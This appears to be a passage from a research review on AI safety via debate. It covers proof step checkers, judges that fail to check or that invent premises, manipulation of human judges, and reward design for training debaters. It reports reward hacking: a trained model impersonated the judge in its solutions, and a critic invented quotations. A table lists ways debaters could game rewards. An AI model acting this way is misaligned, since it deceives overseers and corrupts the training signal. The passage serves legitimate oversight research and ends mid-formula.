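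Zheng and colleagues had people label the steps in 600 chains of reasoning and compared these labels with their program's. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement (the F1 score, averaged over the labels true, false and unknown), the program scored 94 on PrOntoQA-OOD, 91 on ProofWriter and 84 on FOLIO. GPT-4o, prompted to label the steps, scored below 50 on all three. The program also failed to analyse about 1% of the cases in each of the first two datasets and 32% in FOLIO. The researchers left these cases out of their later counts, which could bias the results if the program fails more often on bad arguments than on good ones.

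Language models are less dependable as checkers. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026), four smaller models classified 69% to 85% of steps correctly when asked to find logically invalid ones. Telling the models the right answer to the problem made no consistent difference. If a checker wrongly rejected 15% of valid steps, a sound argument with ten steps would pass about 20% of the time.

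Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested models on complete proofs, 247 of them correct and 53 with an error the researchers had introduced. GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected 12% of the correct proofs and accepted about 9% of the corrupted ones, so the correction would work well with *a* = 0.88 and *b* = 0.09. DeepSeek-V3 rejected every proof, so its *a* and *b* are both zero and no formula can recover the true share from its results. Overall accuracy is a poor guide with this mix of proofs, because a checker that accepted everything would score 82%.

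### What single models' proofs suggest

No published study appears to have run a step checker over whole debate transcripts and compared the results with the judges' verdicts. The validity score that Wang and colleagues calculate for debate speeches comes closest, but their debates are about policy questions, which have no answer key, so no one can say which verdicts were right. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 debates on PrOntoQA would be better material, because every problem in that dataset has a known proof.

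The evidence so far comes from single models that answer a question and give their reasoning, with no opponent and no judge to persuade. It shows how often right answers and valid proofs occur together in that setting.

The oldest evidence suggests the gap may be small. In autumn 2022, Saparov and He ran 48 experiments with 400 problems each on InstructGPT and several versions of GPT-3. They varied the number of inferences, the order of the sentences, and whether the context used invented words, true statements about real things, or false ones. Only the largest version of InstructGPT did better than chance.

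On the problems with five inferences and invented words, they report that 93.2% of that model's steps were strictly valid, 2.4% were broadly valid and 5.9% were invalid. These figures add up to 101.5%, so at least one must be slightly off. Most steps were valid, but that does not mean most arguments were sound, because a full proof with five inferences has 11 lines. If each line had an independent 5.9% chance of being invalid, only about half of these proofs would have no invalid lines.

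Saparov and He also found that the first departure from the ideal proof was usually a valid step that led away from the answer, so invalid steps were not the main reason that proofs failed. The longer the model stayed off the ideal proof, the less likely it was to return to it. A debater with this weakness would often produce the third kind of unsound argument about Fae, a chain of true statements that never reaches the answer.

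Saparov and He found that answer accuracy tracked their most permissive measure of proof quality, and concluded that answer accuracy is a reasonable measure of reasoning. This counts against assuming that many correct verdicts in debate rest on bad arguments.

This evidence is only moderately strong, though. The match may come partly from how lenient that measure is, and it is only between averages for whole experiments. In an experiment with 320 right answers and 320 acceptable proofs, some of the proofs could belong to problems that the model answered wrongly.

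Zheng's experiment compares answers with proofs problem by problem. The researchers collected 10,830 chains of reasoning from ten models, including GPT-3.5, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on problems from PrOntoQA-OOD, ProofWriter and FOLIO. On PrOntoQA-OOD, the simplest dataset, models trained to reason at length and ordinary models had similar answer accuracy, but the quality of their proofs differed widely. More than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's responses on that dataset had the right answer, only true steps and a complete proof. Llama 3.1 8B and other ordinary models often reached the right answer without a complete proof.

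In one such case, GPT-3.5 had to decide whether the statement "Fiona is not big" was true. It instead proved that Anne is big and answered "true", which happened to be right. Zheng and colleagues also noticed that models tend to answer "false" when they are unsure, which produces some right answers by luck.

The size of the gap on PrOntoQA-OOD may be misleading, because the correct answer to every problem in that dataset is "true". A model that always answered "true" would score 100% without reading the context. On ProofWriter, where the correct answer can be "true" or "false", even the reasoning models sometimes gave right answers without complete proofs.

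Training can widen the gap between reaching correct answers and giving sound reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on 40 tasks, rewarding only correct final answers. They then removed the answer from each chain of reasoning and had GPT-4o-mini predict it twice, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the two predictions agreed. For the three-billion-parameter model, sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks, although training generally raised accuracy. On some tasks the model had learned shortcuts, and its reasoning had shrunk to a vague plan. Reasoning can pass this test with steps missing, but a judge would have trouble checking any argument that fails it.

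### How often newer models write valid proofs

More recent models write valid proofs much more often, at least on easy problems. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave 24 models problems in propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". The models had to write each proof in a small formal language that the prompt explained, and a program checked it. The easy set had 400 problems and the hard set had 300. A strict version of the checker rejected any error, while a lenient version repaired slips such as a missing bracket and rejected only serious mistakes, such as a conclusion that does not follow. For the hard set, the table gives the lenient scores.

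| Model | Easy, strict | Easy, lenient | Hard, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 30% | 57% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 1% |

Across 24 models, the lenient checker raised scores on the easy set by an average of 19 percentage points. In one proof that only the lenient checker accepted, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right argument but made a mistake about how the language groups a series of "and"s. A debate checker that did not allow for such mistakes would mark as unsound many arguments that any reader would accept.

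On the hard set, each step could cite at most five earlier statements, and a solver tested whether the conclusion followed from them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou added the limit after OpenAI's models tried to derive the goal in one step from all the premises.

Results on the hard set depended heavily on the type of problem. The strongest models solved nearly all the problems that required following a chain of implications, even a long one. No model reached 40% on problems whose premises contain a hidden counting argument, in which one group of rules requires at least half of certain items and another allows at most half. No small group of premises reveals the conflict, so a model has to consider all the premises together.

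A low error rate per line can still leave an error in most long proofs. Among the nine strongest models, the share of lines with a logical error on the hard set ranged from 0.9% for GPT-5.2 to 4.0% for GPT-5. If errors were independent, a 50-line proof would have a 63% chance of being free of logical errors at the lower rate and a 13% chance at the higher one. Mathematics benchmarks show a similar pattern. In *ProofGap* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each filled 88% of single gaps in proofs but completed only 21% and 14% of whole exercises, respectively. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), leading models scored much lower on full proofs than they do on a contest that grades only answers.

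These results suggest that in debates about problems as simple as Fae's, a strong model on the correct side should nearly always be able to give a sound argument. Correct verdicts on unsound arguments should become more common as the problems get harder or the debaters get weaker. The logic tests cannot measure the size of this increase, because every goal was provable and the models wrote formal proofs instead of persuasive prose.

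The models could usually have caught their own mistakes. In one proof, GPT-5.2 inferred B from "A or B". When the researchers asked it about this inference separately, it rejected the inference and gave the obvious counterexample. They repeated this test for the nine strongest models, taking one faulty step from each proof that contained a logical error. Every model rejected all of its own faulty steps and, on average, rated them as easy to judge. An opponent or judge who examined the faulty step would probably see the error, but in a real debate nobody has picked out that step in advance.

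## When judges accept unsound arguments

A judge can accept a faulty step for at least three reasons. The judge may be unable to recognize the fault, may be able to recognize it but not check the step, or may be swayed by how the debater presents the argument. Using a stronger judge would help with the first problem, changing the judge's instructions with the second, and restricting how debaters write with the third. Most published experiments report only how often judges were wrong, which seldom shows why.

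### Debates over negated proofs

The earliest debates about synthetic proofs come from the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, which covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. The four models that served as judges were far weaker than the best models of 2026, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

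In six of the tasks, the judge could see all the information. One of these tasks included images, and debate and direct answering did not differ significantly on it. The other five used only text: PrOntoQA, school mathematics, and three sets of questions on academic subjects, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The table compares each judge's accuracy on these five tasks after a debate and when answering directly.

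| Judge | Effect of debate on the five text-only tasks together |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | worse |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to benefit much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters, so its result is not very informative about weak judges. The remaining evidence comes from the two models of intermediate strength, which gained little or nothing from debate.

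In the PrOntoQA debates, the wrong option negated the statements in the correct reasoning, so it should have been easy to reject. If we negate every line of the proof about Fae, for example, the wrong option begins "Fae is not a cat" and continues "Each cat is not a carnivore". The context contradicts the first line, so a judge could reject the option after checking one sentence.

The researchers reviewed 12 wrong verdicts on PrOntoQA. In 11 of them, the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, made logical errors of its own. In the twelfth, the debater on the correct side argued poorly. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument, but the judge did not take this into account.

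The researchers also reviewed 12 wrong verdicts on questions about common misconceptions, and only one came from a logical error by the judge. In six, the question was ambiguous and the debater on the wrong side exploited that. In two others, the judge was inattentive and let that debater steer it toward part of the question. Synthetic proofs remove the ambiguity, which makes the judge's reasoning errors easier to see.

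With only twelve debates, the true share of this judge's PrOntoQA mistakes caused by its logic could be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%, even if the debates were a random sample of those mistakes. Because they include only wrong verdicts, they also cannot show how often this judge accepts bad arguments. "Logical error" could describe a judge that made a mistake while working through the proof, or one that never worked through it.

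In Kenton and colleagues' main experiments, judges gave only an answer. When the researchers told judges to write out their reasoning first, accuracy usually stayed the same or fell. The researchers suspect that the weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning from the debaters.

Judges were harder to fool when the model faced an opponent. When a consultant chose which answer to defend and argued without an opponent, judges found it about as convincing when its answer was wrong as when it was right. When the same model faced an opponent, judges were much better at noticing when its answer was wrong, but slightly worse at recognising when it was right.

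### Judges who stop checking

In an experiment published in May 2026, Elasky and colleagues examined whether judges do any checking of their own. One model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model acted as the critic, and a weaker model was the judge. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution.

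The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by always agreeing. The table shows how many points debate added over consultancy. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, for example by tracing the code.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
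|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the last two rows are not statistically significant. In the debates, gpt-oss-20B rarely checked, even though it was prompted to trace the program and trust neither side. When given only the critic's opening speech, it checked in 16% of its correct verdicts.

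A judge can check a solution without being able to find one. Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 29% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash 13%, yet both checked the solution in nearly all the cases they judged correctly. gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems, but it rarely checked solutions once a critic was present. This result is the best evidence so far that some judges have more ability than they use.

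This evidence is not conclusive, because the critics in the two weaker pairings were also no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so even a diligent judge would have gained little from them. With only five pairings, it is hard to separate the two causes. The judge's ability also matters. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did much better without a critic.

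The checking rates are uncertain. Claude Opus labelled the judges' responses using a questionnaire, and no human has yet checked its labels. Each rate comes from 51 to 89 responses, so the margin of error is roughly 10 to 13 points. A judge may also check something without writing it down. Still, a fall from 82% to 31% is too large for sampling error to explain.

The labels also show how judges go wrong. When gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B accepted an incorrect program, they had nearly always taken a shortcut, most often by repeating a debater's claim as if that verified it. On the puzzles, judges who accepted a wrong answer had usually done some work, but they adopted the proposer's rule and checked only whether the answer fitted it. When judges rejected correct solutions, they usually gave a detailed argument that contained a mistake.

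Some correct verdicts were also poorly supported, though verdict accuracy counts them as successes. The reviewing model labelled between 30% and 75% of Qwen3-4B's correct rejections as lucky, depending on the format, because the judge had not done the work needed to justify them.

### A line of code that did not exist

In one of these debates, the judge dismissed a correct objection. The proposed program sets a variable m to 1, doubles it until it is at least n, and prints 4m. When n is 0, the program never doubles m, so it prints 4 instead of the correct answer, 1.

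In its last speech, the critic from gpt-oss-120B raised this case. It mistakenly said that the program prints 0, but it was right that the answer should be 1 and that the program fails. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, responded with a table of checks. In one row, it wrote that the program has a special case for n = 0 and prints 1, but the program has no such line. The judge concluded that the critic was wrong and reported 99% confidence.

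The judge could have avoided this error just by tracing a three-line program on one input, which would also have exposed the critic's mistake about the output. Instead, it rebutted an earlier formula from the critic and never addressed the new objection.

The judge fabricated a premise, in the same sense that debaters do. On a synthetic proof problem, the step checker could examine the judge's written reasons as well as the debaters' arguments. If a judge wrote "the problem states that vertebrates are herbivorous", the checker would find that the problem doesn't state this. Checking both would show whether judges accept premises that debaters fabricated or add their own.

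*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an informal account of the experiment by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a contrasting case in which a critic's objection led the judge to the right ruling. A program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. It rejected values of s below n, but it should have rejected all values below 2n − 1, the smallest possible sum. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples from the problem and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out again and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program should have rejected that input, since the smallest possible sum for three nodes is 5, and the judge correctly ruled that the program was wrong.

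Telling judges to look for faults can also backfire. In another debate, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the Qwen3.5-35B judge claimed to have found a bug, which the line just above it actually prevented. Elasky and colleagues suspected that telling the judge to construct an independent counterexample had encouraged it to invent faults. With a simpler prompt, this judge did better in consultancy and about the same in debate, which cut the gain from debate to 7.3 points. gpt-oss-20B did worse with the simpler prompt, partly because it gave more answers in the wrong format.

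The researchers also tried debates about mathematics but left them out of their main results because the models often reached correct answers through illogical steps. In one debate, the proposer claimed without proof that a certain sequence gives the maximum, and the critic accepted this. The final number was right. They then collected olympiad problems from the previous few months, which the models were less likely to have memorised, and saw the same pattern. They had asked the judge to assess only the final answer, so it could not lose marks for approving bad reasoning.

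### Deleted steps and invented facts

In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) tested judges on flawed reasoning outside a debate. Four fairly small models read worked solutions and judged whether the answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a required computational step, and some contained a plausible but invented fact. The table gives the share that each judge accepted.

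| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96.7% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 98.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% |

The judges passed most of the solutions with a deleted step, which was not necessarily a mistake. They were asked whether the answer followed, not whether the solution showed every step, and the answer still follows if a reader can work out the missing step from the rest. Madiraju accepts this defence and concludes only that the judges are insensitive to omissions. A step checker likewise records "Fae is a cat, so Fae is a vertebrate" as a skipped step, not an invalid one.

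Invented facts are harder to excuse, since a solution that depends on one has not established its answer. But a judge could reasonably accept a solution that would still work without the invented fact, just as an argument about Fae can contain a complete proof and a false remark about mice. The experiment also needed a control group of solutions with plain errors, such as wrong arithmetic, because Qwen2.5-3B answered "valid" to 148 of 150 items in one condition and might have done the same for any solution.

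Gemma-4-26B rejected 29.3% of solutions with invented facts but only 4.7% of those with deleted steps and 2.0% of intact ones. Madiraju had predicted the opposite, that judges would be more lenient towards invented facts than towards gaps. This may be because a judge can notice an invented fact by reading one sentence but has to reconstruct the argument to notice a gap.

Madiraju, however, found that when models solved problems themselves, they objected less often to an unsupported premise if they could calculate with it. When told that Jones was born in Ohio, one model replied that the problem gave no financial information and that it could not work out the total in dollars. When told that Jones sells each item for $3, the same model multiplied and answered $42, although the original problem gave no price. The model cooperated reasonably by accepting the price, since the question supplied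 it. A judge has no such reason to accept a rule that a debater invented, but the rule is useful in the same way because it completes the argument.

### Human judges and presentation

People can also judge an argument by its presentation more than its substance. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used one of four kinds of manipulation: logical fallacies, jargon, extra length, or anchoring, which tries to keep the reader focused on an early piece of information. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

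Together, the four kinds of manipulation moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimate for fallacies alone was 7.1 points, but its interval ran from −3.9 to 18.0, so the experiment does not establish that fallacies have any effect. None of the other three kinds had a statistically significant effect on its own either. The plan allowed about 80 judges for each kind, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably.

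The pooled effect may overstate how well such manipulation would work in general. Liu and colleagues tried every manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent was answering the original argument and could not point out a fallacy that appeared only in the manipulated version. The experiment shows that presentation can influence people, but it hardly tests whether an opponent could undo the effect.

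When asked afterwards, only 30% of people correctly identified which side had used the manipulation, and 11% identified what kind it was. Those who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This suggests that noticing a manipulation helps people resist it, but people who already distrusted a side may also have been more likely to name it as the manipulative one.

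Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right in 63% of debates when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and in 41% when it spoke second. However, that side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two, so the difference could be because the two stories where it spoke first were easier.

In an October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges of debates in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 factual questions. They balanced the human judges so that about half began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy by 16 points.

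Without any instructions about what to believe, the larger AI judges were right about 85% to 93% of the time before the debate, compared with 41% for people, so they had less room to improve. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also instructed models to begin with either a true or a false belief, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%.

| Judge with an assigned belief | Before debate | After debate |
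|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% | 50.8% |

The first two gains are statistically significant, so some AI judges benefit from debate. Others mostly kept their assigned belief. When Claude Sonnet 4 began with a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. But a model that sticks to a belief in its instructions may just be following them, which makes it a poor substitute for a person who is honestly mistaken. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5% after the debates, even without an assigned belief.

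Discussion among judges did not reliably help. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. The most accurate procedure with human judges was a confidence-weighted vote after a debate, which was right 65% of the time.

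Neither of these studies can show whether people accepted unsound arguments. Detective stories and scientific claims have correct answers but no list of permitted premises and inferences. A person could have changed sides because of a good argument, a bad one, or the debater's confident tone.

### Greater leniency or poorer judgement

When an argument's presentation changes the verdict, the judge may have become more willing to accept all arguments, or worse at telling good ones from bad ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* using signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for analysing yes-or-no decisions.

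They asked 14 models whether an answer to a question about an image was correct. The models saw the same answer with and without a plausible explanation. Let H be the share of correct answers that a judge accepts and F the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. The method uses two measures:

*d′* = z(H) − z(F)

*c* = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means the judge is better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A lower *c* means the judge is more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is correct.

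Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of incorrect answers on average. With a plain explanation, they rejected 29.7%. They also rejected fewer correct answers, down from 23.3% to 12.6%. The explanations made the judges more lenient (the average *c* fell by 0.39) but not clearly worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (*d′* showed no clear change).

This effect was barely visible in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points. The explanations also had to be relevant to persuade judges. Generic text made judges slightly less willing to accept an answer, and an explanation for a different question made them much less willing. Explanations written with deliberate persuasion techniques were no more persuasive on average than ordinary ones.

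These judges looked at images and had no opponent's argument to read, so the results may not apply to debates about proofs. The method does apply if the experiment includes both sound and unsound arguments. With only flawed arguments, researchers could not distinguish a judge that had stopped noticing flaws from one that had started accepting every argument.

### A test with matched pairs

With synthetic proofs, comparing arguments that differ in one step can also show whether a judge is unable to check the step, doesn't check it, or is swayed by presentation. For example, three arguments could differ only in their last sentence and all begin, "Fae is a cat, and each cat is a carnivore, so Fae is a carnivore. Carnivores are mammals, so Fae is a mammal."

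| Version | Last sentence | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Every carnivore is not herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous. | passes |
| Fabricated premise | Every mammal is not herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous. | the context does not state the premise |
| Invalid step | Every mammal is warm-blooded, so Fae is not herbivorous. | the conclusion does not follow from the cited premises |

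The sound argument and the one with the fabricated premise differ by one word. The real experiment should use invented words, as PrOntoQA usually does.

Because all three arguments defend the correct answer, the judge has to pick a winner and also decide whether each argument proves its answer from the facts in the problem. The instructions should specify whether skipped steps are acceptable, to avoid the ambiguity in Madiraju's experiment.

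To test whether the judge can check a step, the researcher first shows it the step with only the context and the cited premises. The judge decides whether the context states each premise and whether the conclusion follows. Half of the steps should be sound, because if all were flawed, a judge that rejected every step would seem perfect. If the judge cannot tell sound steps from flawed ones in this test, that is enough to explain its failures in a full debate.

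If it can, the researcher puts the same steps back into full debates, with any tags from the checker hidden. If the judge now accepts the flawed versions, it has the ability to spot the flaws but is not using it successfully. The researcher then repeats the debates with an instruction to check the last sentence before deciding. The instruction goes with both the sound and flawed versions so that it doesn't give away the flaw. If the judge now rejects the flawed arguments and still accepts the sound ones, it probably had not been checking before.

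Testing for presentation requires each argument in two styles, one plain and one confident, with the same premises and steps. The step checker should give identical results for both styles. Suppose the plain versions produce the first row of this table, and two different judges respond to the confident versions as shown in the other rows:

| Style and judge | Accepts sound | Accepts flawed | *d′* | *c* |
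|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, both judges | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Confident, judge A | 96% | 48% | 1.80 | −0.85 |
| Confident, judge B | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |

The confident style makes Judge A more lenient towards all arguments but no worse at telling sound ones from flawed ones, so a stricter standard of proof might correct the effect. Judge B accepts twice as many flawed arguments as before but no more sound ones, so the style is making it miss flaws.

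The opponent's speech should also vary, so that in some debates it says the last step fails and in others it doesn't mention that step. The same objection must also be made against the sound version of the argument, where it is mistaken. A judge that checks the objection will reject only the flawed argument. A judge that defers to critics will reject both, and one that ignores them, as gpt-oss-20B did in the n = 0 case, will accept both. This control is important because in Elasky's three successful pairings, the judge's accuracy after a debate was within about three points of the critic's, a match that simple deference would also produce.

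Pairing each flawed argument with its own sound version also makes the statistics more precise. Suppose a judge sees both versions of 200 arguments, each in a separate run. It accepts only the sound version in 40 pairs, accepts only the flawed version in 10, and gives both versions the same verdict in the other 150. The flaw lowers acceptance by 15 percentage points. If the flaw had no effect, the 50 pairs with different verdicts should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 40 to 10 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments. Each human judge should see only one version of a pair, since comparing the two would reveal the changed step.

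A researcher can avoid relying on planted errors by repairing flawed arguments from real transcripts. The step checker finds arguments on the correct side with exactly one error, and the researcher replaces that step with a valid one in the same style. This works only for arguments with a single small error, so it would leave out the most confused ones.

When an unsound argument relies on a fabricated premise, an experimenter can change the problem and keep the whole debate the same. Suppose the first debater argues that Fae is herbivorous because vertebrates are herbivorous, and the second argues that Fae is not herbivorous because no carnivore is herbivorous. The context of the original problem states only the rule about carnivores, so the second debater's argument is sound. The altered problem replaces that rule with the one about vertebrates, which makes the first debater's argument the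 sound one. The correct verdict is now reversed, but the judge reads the same speeches. A judge that went by presentation alone would choose the same side both times and be right in only one of the two cases.

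## Training on step checks, and arguments outside synthetic problems

A step checker can also supply a reward during debaters' training. A model rewarded only for winning will learn any argument that wins, including unsound ones that the judge fails to reject. Rewarding steps that pass the check would discourage some of these arguments, but it would also encourage debaters to write steps that pass and prove nothing useful.

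### Training on the verdict alone

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model's judgements provide the reward. The model being trained can then earn more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes than by improving at the task. This is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic makes reward hacking harder.

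The researchers trained one model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play two roles. Alice solves a contest-style mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share *r* of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. The researchers compared this with training Alice without a critic, and with rewarding her for matching the known answer.

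| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Known answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The gain of two percentage points is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent. The difference after the peak matters more. Alice's accuracy held steady for much longer with a critic, whereas without one it fell while her reward kept rising.

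Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and was doing so in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice did not learn this impersonation when Bob was present, although she still took shortcuts.

Bob learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but also to quibble over the wording of the problem. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he stopped doing so because his reward was higher when the judge rejected Alice's solution. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited his critiques to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge, he routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution. String matching alone could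 have caught these, since her solution was in the transcript.

Kenton and his co-authors acknowledge that the judge's task was harder because they scored final answers rather than the quality of solutions. A judge who finds an error in Alice's solution still has to work out the right answer, because her answer may be correct anyway. Debate was supposed to spare the judge that work by reducing the dispute to one step.

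Another experiment had Alice write short numbered steps, without a critic. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in the ordinary baseline, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics. No program checked those steps, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of rewarding valid ones.

### Paying for the answer, the steps or both

Experiments that do reward checked steps have trained single models. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ProverQA logic problems in two ways. One version received 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. The other received 1 only if the answer was correct and a prover verified every step. It received 0.3 for a correct answer with an unverified step, and again 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. These are the results on the hard problems:

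| Training | Correct answer | Correct answer and sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 9.0% |
| Reward for the answer | 91.3% | 22.0% |
| Reward for the answer and steps | 93.0% | 76.1% |

After training on answers alone, only about a quarter of the correct answers came with sound reasoning. Adding the steps to the reward raised this to about four fifths without reducing accuracy. A language model graded soundness in the last column, because the formal steps might not cover everything in the written argument. Its grades may be somewhat off, but probably not by enough to explain a 54-point gap. The gap was smaller on puzzles about which of eight people are lying, where the share of responses that were both correct and sound rose from 47.9% to 80.9%.

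Similar evidence comes from formal mathematics. Kim (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used the proof assistant Lean to give feedback on each command in a proof. This worked better in most settings than rewarding only complete proofs.

Debaters would have more ways to exploit such rewards than these models did, because they also have a judge to persuade:

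| Reward | How a debater could game it |
|---|---|
| Winning the verdict | Use any bad argument that the judge accepts. |
| Share of steps that pass | Add valid steps that have no bearing on the question. |
| Sound argument, whatever the verdict | State the answer in one leap and let the checker fill the gap. |
| Verdict and sound argument together | Give the checker a proof and the judge a misleading speech. |

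Suppose Bob writes five lines about Fae, and one invents a rule that another depends on. Three of the five lines pass (60%). If he adds 15 accurate quotations and trivial inferences, 18 of 20 pass (90%), but his argument is as bad as before. Chen's all-or-nothing rule prevents this because the model loses most of its reward if a single step fails.

Combining the two rewards does not guarantee that debaters will learn to write proofs. Under Chen's figures, a debater who wins 90% of the time with unsound arguments earns an average reward of at least 0.27. If failed attempts at a proof earned nothing, attempting proofs would increase its average reward only if more than 27% of them succeeded. Debaters who rarely find proofs would therefore earn more by continuing to persuade the judge with unsound arguments, so training might have to begin with easy problems.

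Training is also difficult for a debater assigned the wrong answer, because no sound argument for it exists. Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that samples several responses to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If only soundness is rewarded, every argument for the wrong answer scores zero, so none is above average and the debater learns nothing. This matters less if debaters can choose their answers, as in the proposal by Irving and colleagues, because they can learn to choose the right one.

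Rewarding valid steps can also stop debate from being zero-sum. If both debaters get a bonus for valid steps, they can both increase their rewards by proving things that neither disputes. Setting each debater's reward to its own score minus its opponent's removes that incentive. Experimenters could then add credit for correct rebuttals, so that a debater gains from exposing a real flaw even in a debate the judge gets wrong.

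*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns such credit separately to each part of a response. For each problem, the model writes three lines of reasoning, which try to show in turn that a statement is true, that it is false and that the premises leave it open. Lean checks the proofs in the first two. Each line of reasoning has its own reward, which affects only the text in that part of the response, while a shared reward for the final answer affects all of it. A bad proof therefore loses credit even when the final answer is right. Across six benchmarks, the method improved on the strongest alternative by an average of 1.8% to 6.4%, depending on the model.

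### Valid steps that add nothing

A model can make endless valid statements without getting closer to an answer. After deriving that Fae is a carnivore, it can say so again, or add that Fae is a carnivore or a teapot. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, address this by paying only for new deductions. In their scheme, a valid step is novel if it meets three conditions:

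- It does not follow from the general rules of the puzzle alone, such as the rule that each house has one owner.
- It does not follow from those rules together with the steps already accepted.
- It does not restate one of the clues.

Let *a* be the accuracy of the final answer, *n* the score for novel steps, *c* the score for steps that are consistent with the answer, and *k* the score for contradictions. If the formal clues are consistent, the reward is

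*R* = *B* + (0.5 + 0.5*a*)(0.40*n* + 0.30*c* − 0.15*k*)

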